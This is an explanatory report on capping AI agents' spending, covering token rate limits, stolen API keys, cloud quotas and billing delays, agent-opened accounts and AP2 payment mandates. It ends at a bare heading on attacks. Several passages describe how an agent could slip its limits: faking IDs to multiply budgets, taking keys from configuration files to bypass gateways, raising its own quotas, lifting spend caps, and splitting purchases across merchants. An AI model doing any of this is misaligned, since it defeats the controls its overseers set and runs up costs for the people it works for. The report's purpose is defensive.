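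Providers also limit requests and tokens per minute, but these limits may not keep a company's bill in check, according to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks. Its 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth, up from tenth in 2025. SC Media, a security news site, quotes OWASP's example of a conversation in which every request stays within the rate limit, but the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100 because the history is resent each time.

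If the cost rises evenly, the hundred turns cost about $25, compared with ten cents if every turn cost as much as the first. Suppose a company runs 20 such sessions at once under a limit of 60 requests a minute, and each turn takes 30 seconds. The sessions send only 40 requests a minute, so the limit never blocks them, and after 50 minutes they have cost about $500.

A limit on tokens per minute tracks cost more closely, because longer requests use up more of it. But an agent that reads two million tokens a minute at $4 per million can stay within a limit of two million tokens per minute and still spend $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day.

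Forcepoint, a security company, demonstrated the same risk with an attacker involved. A research agent consulted a source that the attacker had filled with ever more "related topics" to follow up. Without a call budget or a limit on how deep it could go, the agent made 500 tool calls that cost $10. An agent with both limits, and an automatic stop for tasks that multiply too fast, made one call and spent $0.02.

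Forcepoint ran this as a simulation, with a simulated source instead of a live website. It set the price at two cents a call and the ceiling at 500 calls, so the $10 total doesn't measure what a real attack would cost. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, told SC Media that the attack could cost far more on a live system without the ceiling. The company hasn't seen this attack in the real world. The simulation shows where a limit on steps helps, because the limit stopped the agent at the first sign of trouble, whereas a $10 cap would have allowed all 500 calls.

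### Spending with someone else's key

A thief with a valid API key can run up charges without tricking an agent. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported that a small software business that usually spent $180 a month on Gemini was charged $82,314.44 in 48 hours, mostly for Gemini 3 Pro images and text. The developer said the bill would bankrupt the company. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes the victims as a team of three in Mexico and dates the theft to 11 and 12 February. Both reports rely on the developer's Reddit post.

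The thief spent about $1,715 an hour on average. At that rate, a project cap with a ten-minute delay would have limited the overshoot to roughly $286. Google's account cap might have helped much less, because an account moves to the highest tier automatically once it has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since its first payment. A customer who spends $180 a month reaches that tier in six months, and the cap is then at least $20,000, more than a hundred times their usual monthly spending.

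The AI research organisation METR (2026) reported a similar theft. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR lost no money because the model developer had supplied the credits free, but this also helped the theft go unnoticed. Because METR wasn't paying, it had "no natural token spend ceiling", as The Stack reports. Rate-limit errors didn't alarm its staff either, because their large evaluations often produce spurious ones. The thieves used about $1,200 of credits an hour, less than in the Gemini case, but for ten times as long.

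A third case involves a family tyre shop in Brazil. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the shop was billed about $14,000 in June 2026. The account's owner says nobody stole anything secret. The key was for Google Maps, and websites include such keys in their public code, but this one had gained access to Gemini without the family's knowledge. The owner says the billing data took ten hours to appear, far longer than the ten minutes Google gives for project caps. The bill is well above Google's caps for its two lower paid tiers, so the account may have been in the highest tier, or the late count may have let the spending through.

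Truffle Security had reported this flaw in Google's keys in February. According to its *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, Gemini now rejects keys that have no restrictions, and Google planned to reject all keys of the old type by September. This fix is a permission scope. It stops anyone from using a Maps key for Gemini, but it doesn't limit the bill if someone steals a key meant for Gemini.

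Many other stories of runaway bills lack a named company, an invoice or a first-hand account. Cloudflare's announcement mentions "countless horror stories" without identifying one. Its example of an automated job that uses 50 million tokens in a weekend would cost between $200 and $1,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, depending on how many of the tokens were output.

### Caps on employees

Some employers now cap their own staff's AI spending. Apple is limiting its engineers to $200 of AI use a day and may cut other employees' allowance to $25, according to a November 2026 Bloomberg report cited in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. Over 21 working days, $200 a day comes to $4,200 a month, which is more than eight times Cloudflare's example of $500 for an ordinary employee and about twice its figure for a senior engineer. A daily cap also prevents staff from saving their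 allowance for an expensive job. An engineer who spends nothing from Monday to Thursday still has only $200 on Friday, whereas a weekly cap of $1,000 would let them spend the full amount that day.

Advertising agencies have tried several kinds of spending caps. PMG allows each employee $50 a day, and a manager talks to anyone who reaches the cap more than once, either to raise the limit or to suggest a different model. Dept caps teams instead of individuals. At Brainlabs, employees who use up their allowance show the results to their department head, who moves them to a higher tier if the work is good. Similarly, members of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise can request a higher monthly limit, and administrators review the requests.

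Managers who favour caps say that caps make people choose more carefully what they use models for. At the agency Roast, which has had caps since March, they led some employees to move repetitive tasks to ordinary software. The argument against caps is that they discourage experiments whose value nobody can know in advance. These are managers' impressions, and none of them offers measurements of how caps affect the work.

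Both sides also expect AI to become more expensive once its developers want a return on their investment. Supporters of caps conclude that companies should learn to economise now, while opponents think they should use as much AI as possible before prices rise. Recent list prices don't show this increase. Anthropic charges less for input to Claude Opus 5.5 than for input to Claude Opus 5. If prices keep falling, a fixed dollar cap will buy more work each year, and this argument for strict caps will weaken.

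An employee's spending cap also has to cover the agents they start, since one person can start dozens. Whether it does depends on whether the agents' requests are attributed to that employee.

### Spending that the cap never counts

A cap applies only to traffic that passes through the account or gateway tracking usage. The attribution problem is that a request can be charged to the right person only if it reliably identifies them.

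Cloudflare's basic limits are weak when they rely on labels, because the gateway accepts whatever labels a program sends. If a rule gives each agent ID a $10 budget, an agent that can write its own requests could change its ID whenever the budget ran out, and could spend $1,000 by using a hundred IDs. A second rule that ignores labels would still cap the total. Cloudflare's stronger option is to make users log in through its access service, which then adds a verified user ID to each request. Agents that log in with a service token, a credential for software, have no user ID, so a company needs a separate rule for them.

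An agent can also bypass the gateway if it can obtain the provider's key, for example from a configuration file. The tyre-shop post describes the same problem with an app's own rate limits, which don't affect anyone who calls Google directly with the app's key. Calls that bypass the gateway would still count toward a cap on the company's account with the provider. The most robust arrangement is to store the provider's keys only on the gateway and also cap the account.

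Anthropic's gateway normally sends everyone's requests with one shared credential, so the provider's bill shows them as a single customer. A spending cap on that account would stop a runaway agent, but it would also block everyone else who uses the gateway.

Even a single provider may count spending on its products separately. OpenAI counts spending in a ChatGPT workspace separately from API spending, so a cap on one doesn't limit the other. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a similar split in Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. A task an employee sends in a shared channel counts toward the organisation's monthly limit, but the same task sent in a private message from a connected Claude account counts toward the employee's own subscription.

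These caps don't cover spending on accounts that an employee or agent opens with another provider, or on cloud servers, which are billed separately and often with much longer delays.

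## Cloud quotas, cloud bills and accounts that agents open

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out servers, storage and hosted software. They set quotas on how much a customer can hold at once and check them when the customer asks for something new. Billing budgets track money, using cost data that arrives minutes or hours after the customer uses the service. An agent with cloud credentials can run into either limit.

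### Quotas on servers

Every new AWS account has default quotas, most of which apply separately to each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a request that would take the account over a quota fails, and the customer can then release capacity or ask for a higher quota. AWS checks before the server starts, so usage does not exceed the quota.

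The main quota on servers counts vCPUs, a rented server's virtual processors. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its separate European cloud, gives a default of five vCPUs for standard servers and zero for the P and G families, which carry GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Stopped servers don't count toward the quota. With five vCPUs, a customer can run one server with four vCPUs but not an m5.2xlarge, a common type with eight.

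Older AWS accounts often have much higher vCPU limits than new ones. In *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, a question on AWS's help forum, a user reported a limit of five vCPUs, although an AWS FAQ listed the default as 1,152, with a note that new accounts might start lower.

The quota applies separately in each region. AWS's *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas* lists 34 regions outside the US government cloud, so an account with access to all of them and five vCPUs in each could run 170 vCPUs. The same guide lists default quotas of five fixed internet addresses per region and 20 new Reserved Instances a month. A Reserved Instance is a commitment to pay for a server for one or three years in return for a discount. At 20 a month, an account could make 240 of these long-term commitments in a year.

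Google Cloud applies its quotas to each project separately, so usage in one project doesn't reduce what another can use. Some new accounts also have a quota that caps their total across all regions, which AWS's regional quotas don't do. In Google Cloud's example, a customer with 48 vCPUs left in one region but 32 left across all regions can launch only 32. Having quota doesn't guarantee a server, because the region may have run out.

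Google doesn't publish default quotas for servers, since they differ between projects and may rise as a customer uses more. On Google's developer forum, one user reported a quota of 12 vCPUs across all regions (*Increase CPUS_ALL_REGIONS quota*). Another had $300 of free credit but couldn't spend it on the GPU they wanted to test, because their quota for that GPU was zero (*$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*).

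A quota on servers also limits how fast an account can spend on them. If a vCPU costs five cents an hour, a quota of five vCPUs limits spending to 25 cents an hour, or $180 over 30 days. A quota of 1,152 vCPUs would allow $57.60 an hour, or $41,472 over 30 days.

### Who can raise a quota

AWS doesn't charge for raising a quota, only for what the customer then uses. Customers can request an increase on a web page or through an API call, which AWS's *ServiceQuotas / Client / request_service_quota_increase* describes. An agent with permission to make that call can therefore request a higher quota itself.

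AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes an optional mode in which AWS requests an increase on the customer's behalf when usage passes 80% of a quota, and again at 95%. AWS (2025) announced the automatic increases on 25 November 2025. Software handles these requests and may reject them without a detailed reason. Requests that a customer submits by hand go to AWS staff, who can consider the customer's circumstances and may approve an increase that the software refused.

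Google has a similar tool, the quota adjuster. When a project's peak usage comes close to a quota, the adjuster tries to raise the quota, typically by 10–20%, and never lowers it. It covers ordinary processors and several types of GPU, but only for projects with enough history to predict their needs. If Google Cloud approves every request, the quota only slows an agent down, because it doubles after four increases of 20% or eight of 10%.

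Cloud providers encourage customers to automate requests for quota increases because reaching a quota can interrupt a growing business. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* treats reaching a quota as a threat to stability and suggests creating increase requests automatically. But a company that uses a quota to restrain an agent wants that interruption.

Google gives agents a tool for requesting quota increases through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An example prompt in Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Quotas remote MCP server* tells an agent to request 16 NVIDIA L4 GPUs in one region. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the request includes the new value, a contact email address and a justification, so the agent may write the justification for its own quota increase.

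Google still decides whether to grant a quota increase, and it can be strict with small customers. *Unable to increase GPU quota* describes a request for a single GPU to train a speech model, costing $35 to $140 a month. Google's system automatically rejected the request, although billing was active on the account.

A customer can also set a quota below the value Google has approved, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* suggests as an extra guardrail. The quota adjuster does not change quotas capped this way. But anyone with the Cloud Quotas Admin role can raise the quota back to the approved value without new approval from Google, so the cap restrains an agent only if the agent lacks permission to change quotas.

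### Billing budgets

AWS Budgets tracks a customer's costs against an amount the customer chooses. It can send an alert when spending passes a threshold or is forecast to pass it. AWS updates the figures up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart, and says the underlying billing data is updated at least once a day. It warns that costs may pass the threshold before the alert goes out and may continue to rise afterwards.

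A user studying for an AWS exam reports in *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples* that they had set a budget to prevent charges, but the account had exceeded it several times over by the time the first alert arrived.

AWS Budgets can also take an action at a threshold. In AWS's example, at 80% of the budget it applies a policy that denies the account permission to create more resources. This narrower permission scope stops an agent from starting another server, but servers that are already running continue to add to the bill, so the action does not fully stop spending.

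Google has come closer to one. On 28 July 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced spend caps that pause a service when its spending reaches a set monthly amount. For AI services, the pause comes "within minutes". Google can act this quickly because the caps use estimated costs at list prices, before discounts. Actual costs usually appear on billing reports within a day but can take more than 24 hours.

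Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists the services that customers can cap:

- the Gemini API
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI
- Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs without their having to manage a server
- Cloud Run functions, for small programs that run in response to an event

Spend caps don't cover Compute Engine, the service that rents out virtual servers, so no cap applies if an agent starts a large server there. Each cap covers one service in one project, so a company with five projects that each use all four covered services would need 20 caps.

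When a cap takes effect, Google refuses new requests but finishes those already running, and the customer pays for any overshoot. Fixed charges for resources that stay in place, such as storage, also continue. The cap lifts automatically when the next month begins. (Nambi's announcement says that it stays until somebody lifts it by hand, but the newer guide describes both.)

If an administrator lifts a cap early without raising the amount, that service has no cap for the rest of the month. An agent whose project reached a $500 cap on the 5th could then spend any sum on the service until the 1st. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its caps and restarts the paused services. An agent with permission to edit budgets or move projects could therefore remove its own limit.

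Customers who want to stop everything can follow Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*, which explains how to write a small program that disconnects a project from its billing account when the budget runs out. Google then shuts down every service in the project, including the free ones and Compute Engine servers. The program acts on budget notifications, which arrive late, and Google says it can't guarantee that spending will stay within the budget. Google's Python sample starts in simulation mode, so it only records that it would have disabled billing until the customer changes one line.

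### How much a delay costs

Suppose S(t) is the amount an account has really spent by time t, and the billing system's figures are d hours old. At time t the system shows S(t − d). If it stops the account when the displayed figure reaches the cap B, the account has by then also spent whatever it used in the last d hours. At a constant rate of r dollars an hour,

total = B + r × d,

so the overshoot is the spending rate times the delay. A learner with a tiny budget can therefore exceed it several times over.

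The stolen Gemini key from the previous section cost its owner about $1,715 an hour. The table applies that rate to the delays that Google and AWS describe.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Overshoot at $1,715 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Google's project caps on the Gemini API | $286 |
| 8 hours | Shorter typical gap between AWS Budgets updates | $13,720 |
| 12 hours | Longer typical gap between AWS Budgets updates | $20,580 |
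| 24 hours | Minimum update frequency of AWS's billing data; roughly when Google's actual costs appear | $41,160 |

Google's newer spend caps have no row because "within minutes" is too imprecise, but each minute of delay costs about $29 at this rate.

The AWS rows are estimates. When spending passes the budget, the next update may be moments or 12 hours away, and even that update may use incomplete billing data. When the system only sends an alert, d also includes the time until somebody acts on it. An alert that arrives at 8 p.m. on Friday and goes unread until 8 a.m. on Monday adds 60 hours, or $102,900.

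The estimate is also too low if the agent's hourly spending rises during the delay. Suppose an agent is spending $10 an hour when it passes its budget, and it starts another $10-an-hour server every hour. With a delay of 12 hours, the simple formula gives an overshoot of $120, but the actual overshoot is $10 + $20 + … + $120 = $780.

To be safe, r should be the highest rate the account could reach, and for servers this is where the quota helps. If the quota allows Q vCPUs at a price of p dollars an hour each, then r can't exceed Q × p, and

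overshoot ≤ Q × p × d.

At five cents per vCPU-hour and with a 24-hour delay, an account with a quota of five vCPUs can overspend by at most $6, while one with a quota of 1,152 can overspend by $1,382. A new account's low quota may therefore protect its owner better than a billing alert does. This bound covers only vCPU charges in one region and holds only while the quota is unchanged. Storage, data transfer and calls to AI models have their own rates.

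### Limits that AWS recommends for agents

AWS's advice on agents doesn't rely on these bills. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* tells developers to check budgets before each invocation, "not alerts after the fact". It recommends separate budgets at several levels, because each catches a different problem:

- a limit per cycle of the agent's loop catches a single cycle that runs away
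- a limit per task catches a request that takes too many cycles
- a limit per day catches heavy use that continues across many tasks

AWS also recommends ending a session when it reaches a set number of cycles or a set token cost, and limiting its tool calls separately. A tool call can cost money twice, once for the outside service and again for the tokens the model uses to read the result. When the conversation nears the model's maximum length, the harness should summarise it. Developers should also review the cost before giving an agent expensive new tools or a more expensive model.

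AWS suggests slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget, before stopping it. Suppose an agent spends $10 an hour with a budget of $100 a day, and the platform halves its speed at $80 and again at $90. It reaches $80 after eight hours, $90 after ten and $100 after 14. That is four hours later than at full speed, which leaves more time for the agent to finish or for somebody to notice. Slowing it down also reduces the overshoot if the meter runs an hour late, from $10 to $2.50.

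The advice depends on software outside the agent applying the limits. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for hosting agents, includes a gateway between an agent and its tools. Developers write permission rules in Cedar, an AWS language, and the gateway checks each tool call against them. An attacker who tricks the model with a misleading prompt can't change these rules, because the model doesn't apply them.

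A Cedar rule decides on one request at a time, so a daily budget also needs a component that keeps the running total and supplies it with each request. AWS tells developers to track cycles and costs per session but doesn't name a component that adds up a day's sessions. Neither the gateway nor the harness counts the later cost of rented servers, which appears only on the AWS bill.

### Accounts that agents open through Stripe

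The agents discussed so far work in accounts that somebody has already set up. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents can create Cloudflare accounts themselves, buy internet domains and put software online. They do this through Stripe Projects, a service from the payments company Stripe that was in open beta at the time. Cloudflare and Stripe designed the protocol for this together.

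In Cloudflare's example, a user who has never had a Cloudflare account wants a new website:

1. The user installs Stripe's command-line program with the Projects add-on, logs in to Stripe, starts a project and asks a coding agent to build the site and put it on a new domain.
2. The agent runs a command that lists the services on offer, including Cloudflare's domain registration, and chooses what it needs.
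3. The agent asks to add a service. Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare, which creates an account for the user's email address. If the address already has an account, the user has to approve the agent's access to it.
4. Cloudflare sends back an API token, a credential that software presents with each request. Stripe's program stores the token, and the agent can use it.
5. The agent puts the site online and buys the domain. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token that lets it charge the user, so the agent never sees a card number. If the user hasn't given Stripe a means of payment, the agent asks for one.

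The user has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service and may have to approve some steps, but the agent can otherwise go from having no account to a working website without a person filling in a form.

By default, Stripe limits an agent to $100 a month with any one provider, so an agent that uses ten providers from Stripe's catalogue can spend $1,000 a month without exceeding any of its caps. Cloudflare suggests setting budget alerts on the Cloudflare account after raising the limit, but an alert doesn't stop spending.

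Cloudflare's announcement doesn't describe what happens when spending reaches $100. Stripe can refuse a fixed-price purchase before it goes through, but the protocol also allows services that charge by usage. For those, the provider counts the usage and sends the charge afterwards, so refusing the payment wouldn't undo the usage. The announcement also doesn't specify whether one user's projects share a single cap.

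Cloudflare invites any platform with logged-in users to connect agents to its services as Stripe does. The $100 default is Stripe's, and the announcement doesn't require other platforms to set one. A payment token differs from a payment mandate, which records what the user has agreed to buy.

### What remains after the payment

In its announcement, Cloudflare presents the $100 monthly cap as part of the answer to the worry that an agent might start "buying dozens of domains". If a domain costs $10 a year, an agent that buys nothing else from Cloudflare can register ten a month under the cap. After 12 months it would hold 120 domains without having spent more than $100 in any month. Renewals would then use up the whole cap, so the number would stay at 120.

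More generally, if the cap is B dollars a month and an item costs p dollars and lasts L months, the agent can hold up to

N = (B / p) × L

items at once. A monthly cap thus limits holdings only through their price and lifetime. With B = $100, p = $10 and L = 12, N is 120. If the same domains cost $2 each, N would be 600. As p approaches zero, N grows without limit, so a dollar cap doesn't limit free items at all.

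Opening an account is free, so it never counts toward the $100. It still gives the agent a place to store data and run programs, and an access token. The dollar count resets at the end of the month, but this doesn't close the account or cancel the token.

The website also stays online after the agent has finished. If its hosting is billed by usage, the charges count toward later months, but usage within a free allowance adds no charge. A session budget like Anthropic's would pause the agent but not a program that the agent has already put online at another company. That program could even call an AI model and continue the work as a second agent, and its tokens would then count toward whichever account its key belongs to.

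New accounts may also come with credit. Cloudflare offers $100,000 in credits to new startups that incorporate through Stripe Atlas. The announcement doesn't make clear whether usage paid for with credits counts toward Stripe's cap. If it doesn't, a startup's agent could use as much in credits as the cap would allow it to buy in 83 years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas documentation* advertises $300 of credit for new customers and free monthly use of more than 20 products. The announcement doesn't list Google or AWS among the companies where agents can open accounts, but credits and free allowances are common in the industry.

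Each new account can also have its own quota. If an agent could open ten AWS accounts with the default quotas, it would have 50 vCPUs in a region instead of five. It would still have no GPUs from the P and G families, because the default quota for those is zero. Low defaults for new accounts limit what an agent gains by opening many of them, at least for the most expensive hardware. Google Cloud can also limit the number of projects a customer creates, which stops the customer from multiplying other quotas by creating more projects.

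Stripe Projects has a limit of this kind too, though apparently not by design. Cloudflare looks for an existing account under the user's email address before it creates one, so one Stripe login should lead to only one Cloudflare account. This check doesn't limit accounts across companies, because each provider has its own account list.

A quota on how many domains an agent can hold at once would control them better than a monthly budget does. By default, AWS allows an account five fixed internet addresses in a region. If Cloudflare similarly allowed an agent five domains at a time, a request for a sixth would fail whatever the price. The announcement mentions no such quota. Unless the user keeps a list of what the agent has opened, the only record may be spread across accounts at every provider the agent has used.

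## Payment mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The payment token that Stripe gives Cloudflare lets Cloudflare charge a user, but it doesn't prove that the user agreed to a particular purchase. In ordinary online shopping, merchants and card issuers can assume that a person clicked "buy". When an agent places the order, the merchant can't tell whether the user wanted the item, the agent misread the request, or somebody tricked the agent. If the user later disputes the charge, neither the merchant nor the bank can show who was at fault.

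A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised, and the signature exposes any later change. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for creating and checking mandates. Google announced it in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is absent. Google has contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance group developing specifications for payments by agents.

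### Five roles and two kinds of mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods and checks that the user authorised this basket.
- The credential provider supplies the means of payment, such as a card, once it has checked that the agent may use it.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.
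- The trusted surface is a screen that shows users what they are approving and collects their consent.

One company can play several roles. For example, the developer of a shopping agent might also run the trusted surface and act as the credential provider. AP2 treats any agent in a transaction as a potential attacker, so the trusted surface can't use a language model. The other parties may use one, but they must run their checks in ordinary code.

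The protocol has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network.

Both types can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits in advance, such as one pair of a particular shoe for at most $200. A closed mandate authorises a particular purchase at its final price. Users who are present approve the closed mandates themselves. If they expect to be absent, they approve open mandates, and the agent later signs closed mandates that must stay within those limits.

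### A purchase while the user is away

The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concerns a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. With the gaps filled in, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks the agent to buy one pair from a particular merchant for at most $200. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the item and the merchant, and an open payment mandate with the merchant and the maximum price.
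2. The trusted surface shows both drafts to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The surface signs them, and the user leaves. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandates can't use them without the matching secret key. The sample mandates expire after one hour.
3. The agent finds the shoes. The merchant writes out a checkout with a price of $199 and signs it.
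4. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs both with its secret key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anybody alters it.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and confirms that the merchant and the $199 price fit the user's limits. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
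6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks that the checkout is the one it signed and that the basket matches the user's request, then asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The processor checks that the token covers this checkout and takes the payment. It sends a signed payment receipt to the agent and the credential provider, and the merchant gives the agent a checkout receipt.

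A party that finds a problem returns a receipt with an error. The merchant or the credential provider can also return the error `unresolved_constraint`, which brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what each party received. AP2 leaves others to decide who bears the loss.

In step 2, AP2 accepts either the user's own signature or that of an agent provider, a company that supplies agents and that the checking parties trust. If the provider signs, the proof that a person agreed depends on the provider's honesty and on the security of its trusted surface.

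### What an open mandate can limit

A checkout mandate can restrict the merchants, the items and the quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints on the payment.

| Constraint | What it sets | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | Which merchants may receive the money | Permission scope |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use | Permission scope |
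| Allowed payment initiation providers | Which companies may start a payment from the user's bank account | Permission scope |
| Amount range | Highest and, optionally, lowest price of a purchase | Permission scope |
| Execution date | Earliest and latest payment date | Permission scope |
| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to | Permission scope |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times | Rate limit and cap on uses |
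| Budget | Total amount across all uses | Cumulative cap |

A credential provider can check the first six by looking at the current purchase alone. The last two require a record of earlier purchases.

A mandate limits the agent only through the constraints it includes. If a user allows purchases "on demand", a frequency that AP2 offers, and sets neither a budget nor a maximum number of uses, the agent can keep buying. An expiry date would eventually stop it, but AP2 only recommends one. AP2 also advises making the validity period as short as the task allows, which doesn't suit repeat purchases, since a mandate for twelve monthly purchases has to stay valid for at least eleven months.

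### The budget rule

Let B be the budget, let a₁, …, aₖ₋₁ be the amounts of the purchases already approved under a mandate, and let aₖ be the amount of the next one. The credential provider may approve the next purchase only if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ₋₁ + aₖ ≤ B.

After approval, the new amount is added to the total. Because the price is known before payment, this limit, unlike the model budgets in earlier sections, cannot be exceeded if the total is accurate and the provider handles one purchase at a time.

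Suppose a user signs a mandate for monthly purchases with at most twelve uses and a total budget of $1,000, and the agent buys $100 of coffee each month. The tenth purchase brings the total to $1,000, which the rule allows. The eleventh would bring it to $1,100, so the credential provider refuses it, even though the mandate has two uses left. If each order cost $80 instead, the agent could use the mandate all twelve times and spend $960.

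In general, if the highest allowed price is M and the mandate allows N uses, spending under one mandate can't exceed the smaller of B and N × M.

Each of the eight constraints applies only to a single mandate. If the user signs a second mandate with the same terms, the agent can make ten more purchases and spend another $1,000. With n such mandates, it can spend n × $1,000. The user must approve each new open mandate on the trusted surface, so the total depends on how many they approve. AP2 sets no overall limit per user, though the card's credit limit still applies.

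The wording of the recurrence rule leaves some cases unclear. A purchase passes if the maximum number of uses is at least the "current occurrences", so if that count excludes the purchase under review, a limit of twelve allows a thirteenth. The rule also measures the time since the agent last presented a payment mandate, whether or not the payment succeeded. If the card is declined in March, the agent may have to wait until April to try again.

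Under AP2, the party checking the budget adds each approved amount to the total, but the protocol has no rule for subtracting that amount if the customer returns the goods. A returned $100 purchase could therefore still use up a tenth of the coffee budget.

### Who keeps the total

The budget works only if someone keeps a record of earlier purchases. The rule requires "tracking the total amount spent" but doesn't specify who should do it. Elsewhere, AP2 makes the credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network responsible for checking the payment constraints. The credential provider is therefore the natural record-keeper, since it also sees every payment mandate that draws on the user's account with it.

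This arrangement may fail when a mandate allows several ways to pay. AP2's example lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If separate credential providers handle the two and don't share records, each could approve purchases up to the full budget, so a $1,000 budget would allow $2,000 of spending.

Under AP2, the shopping agent also must not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This is meant to stop it from approving several checkouts under one mandate, but taken literally, it would also forbid the repeat purchases that the recurrence constraint allows. The rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the rule can't replace a count kept by someone else.

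A feature request on the project's GitHub page, written about an earlier version of the mandates, asked who would enforce a total when an agent shops with several merchants. It suggested three answers, each with a drawback:

- The agent could report how much of the budget remains, but then everybody has to trust the agent.
- The mandate could carry a list of purchases signed by each merchant, but the merchants would learn where else the user shops.
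- An outside service could track the spending and sign statements of the remaining budget, but every purchase would then depend on that service.

*Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a code sample proposed for AP2's GitHub repository, shows how an agent can exceed its budget by buying from more than one merchant. An agent with a $100 budget spends $60 with one merchant and $60 with another. Each merchant runs AP2's budget check with its own records, finds no earlier spending and approves the purchase, so the agent spends $120 in total. If m merchants each kept their own total, an agent with a budget of B could spend up to m × B.

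The sample proposes a single budget service that both merchants call before taking payment. The service checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, so two simultaneous requests can't both reserve the same $60. After the first merchant's request, $40 remains and the service refuses the second. The service confirms a reservation when the payment succeeds and releases it if the payment fails. The sample only simulates this service inside the demonstration program.

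The example shows that AP2's budget calculation takes the earlier total as an input, so the result is only as reliable as the records of whoever runs the calculation. It doesn't show that every AP2 purchase from two merchants would overspend, because merchants check the budget in the sample, while AP2 assigns that check to the credential provider.

At least one implementation doesn't keep that total yet. FARIGATE, a product that checks an agent's mandates before allowing a payment, enforces the limits on merchants, amounts and dates. It records the budget and recurrence constraints but doesn't enforce them, because doing so requires information about earlier purchases. Its developers plan to add enforcement later. In the coffee example, FARIGATE would let the eleventh purchase through and note that it hadn't checked the budget. Cycles offers an open-source add-on for AP2 that decides whether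 an agent may still attempt a payment. The add-on's stated purposes include stopping the overuse of open mandates.

Payment companies can keep such a count. Dakota, which has its own form of spending mandate for agents, meters spending both per payee and across all payees. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* explains the calculation:

remaining budget = cap − money already spent − payments scheduled but not yet made.

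In Dakota's example, an agent has spent 4,500 this month and has a 1,000 payment scheduled, leaving 14,500, so the monthly cap must be 20,000. A customer can also set a lifetime cap for the mandate, which never resets. Raising the cap doesn't erase earlier spending.

Another payment may use the remaining amount after someone looks it up, because Dakota doesn't reserve it. Dakota checks the mandate again when each payment falls due. If it can't read one of the amounts in its records, it refuses the payment. By default, Anthropic's gateway instead lets requests through when it can't reach its spending records.

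### Cents or dollars

AP2 defines the price in a closed payment mandate in the currency's smallest unit, so 27999 means $279.99. The minimum and maximum of the amount range use the same unit and must be whole numbers. But in the May 2026 text of the *Payment Mandate* guide, the example range runs from 10.00 to 100.50, values that are written with decimals and look like dollars. The guide doesn't state a unit for the budget, and the example budget is 1000.00.

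If a developer copies that budget of 1000, meaning $1,000, and the agent's first purchase is for $100, the closed mandate records the purchase as 10000. Software that compares the two numbers directly would refuse it as over budget. The user would not get the service but would lose no money.

The opposite mistake is more expensive. If a developer writes the same budget in cents, as 100000, and the credential provider reads it as dollars, the agent has a budget of $100,000. The guide's complete sample mandate uses cents, with a maximum of 20000 for shoes costing 19900, so developers who follow it should get the amount range right, but the sample contains no budget.

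### Passing a mandate to another agent

An open mandate works only with the key of the agent it names. A shopping agent that wants a helper agent to buy part of an order would have to pass on some of its authority. AP2 version 0.2 does not cover this, and its designers say only that it is possible in principle.

A standard for delegation would need a rule for sharing the budget among agents. If an agent with $1,000 gave each of five helpers a copy of its limits, and nobody added up their purchases, the helpers could spend $5,000 in total. The agent could instead give each helper $200, but then one might run out while another had money left. A shared running total would let all five draw on the same $1,000, but every credential provider involved would need to see that total before approving a purchase.

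### How attackers can get around a mandate

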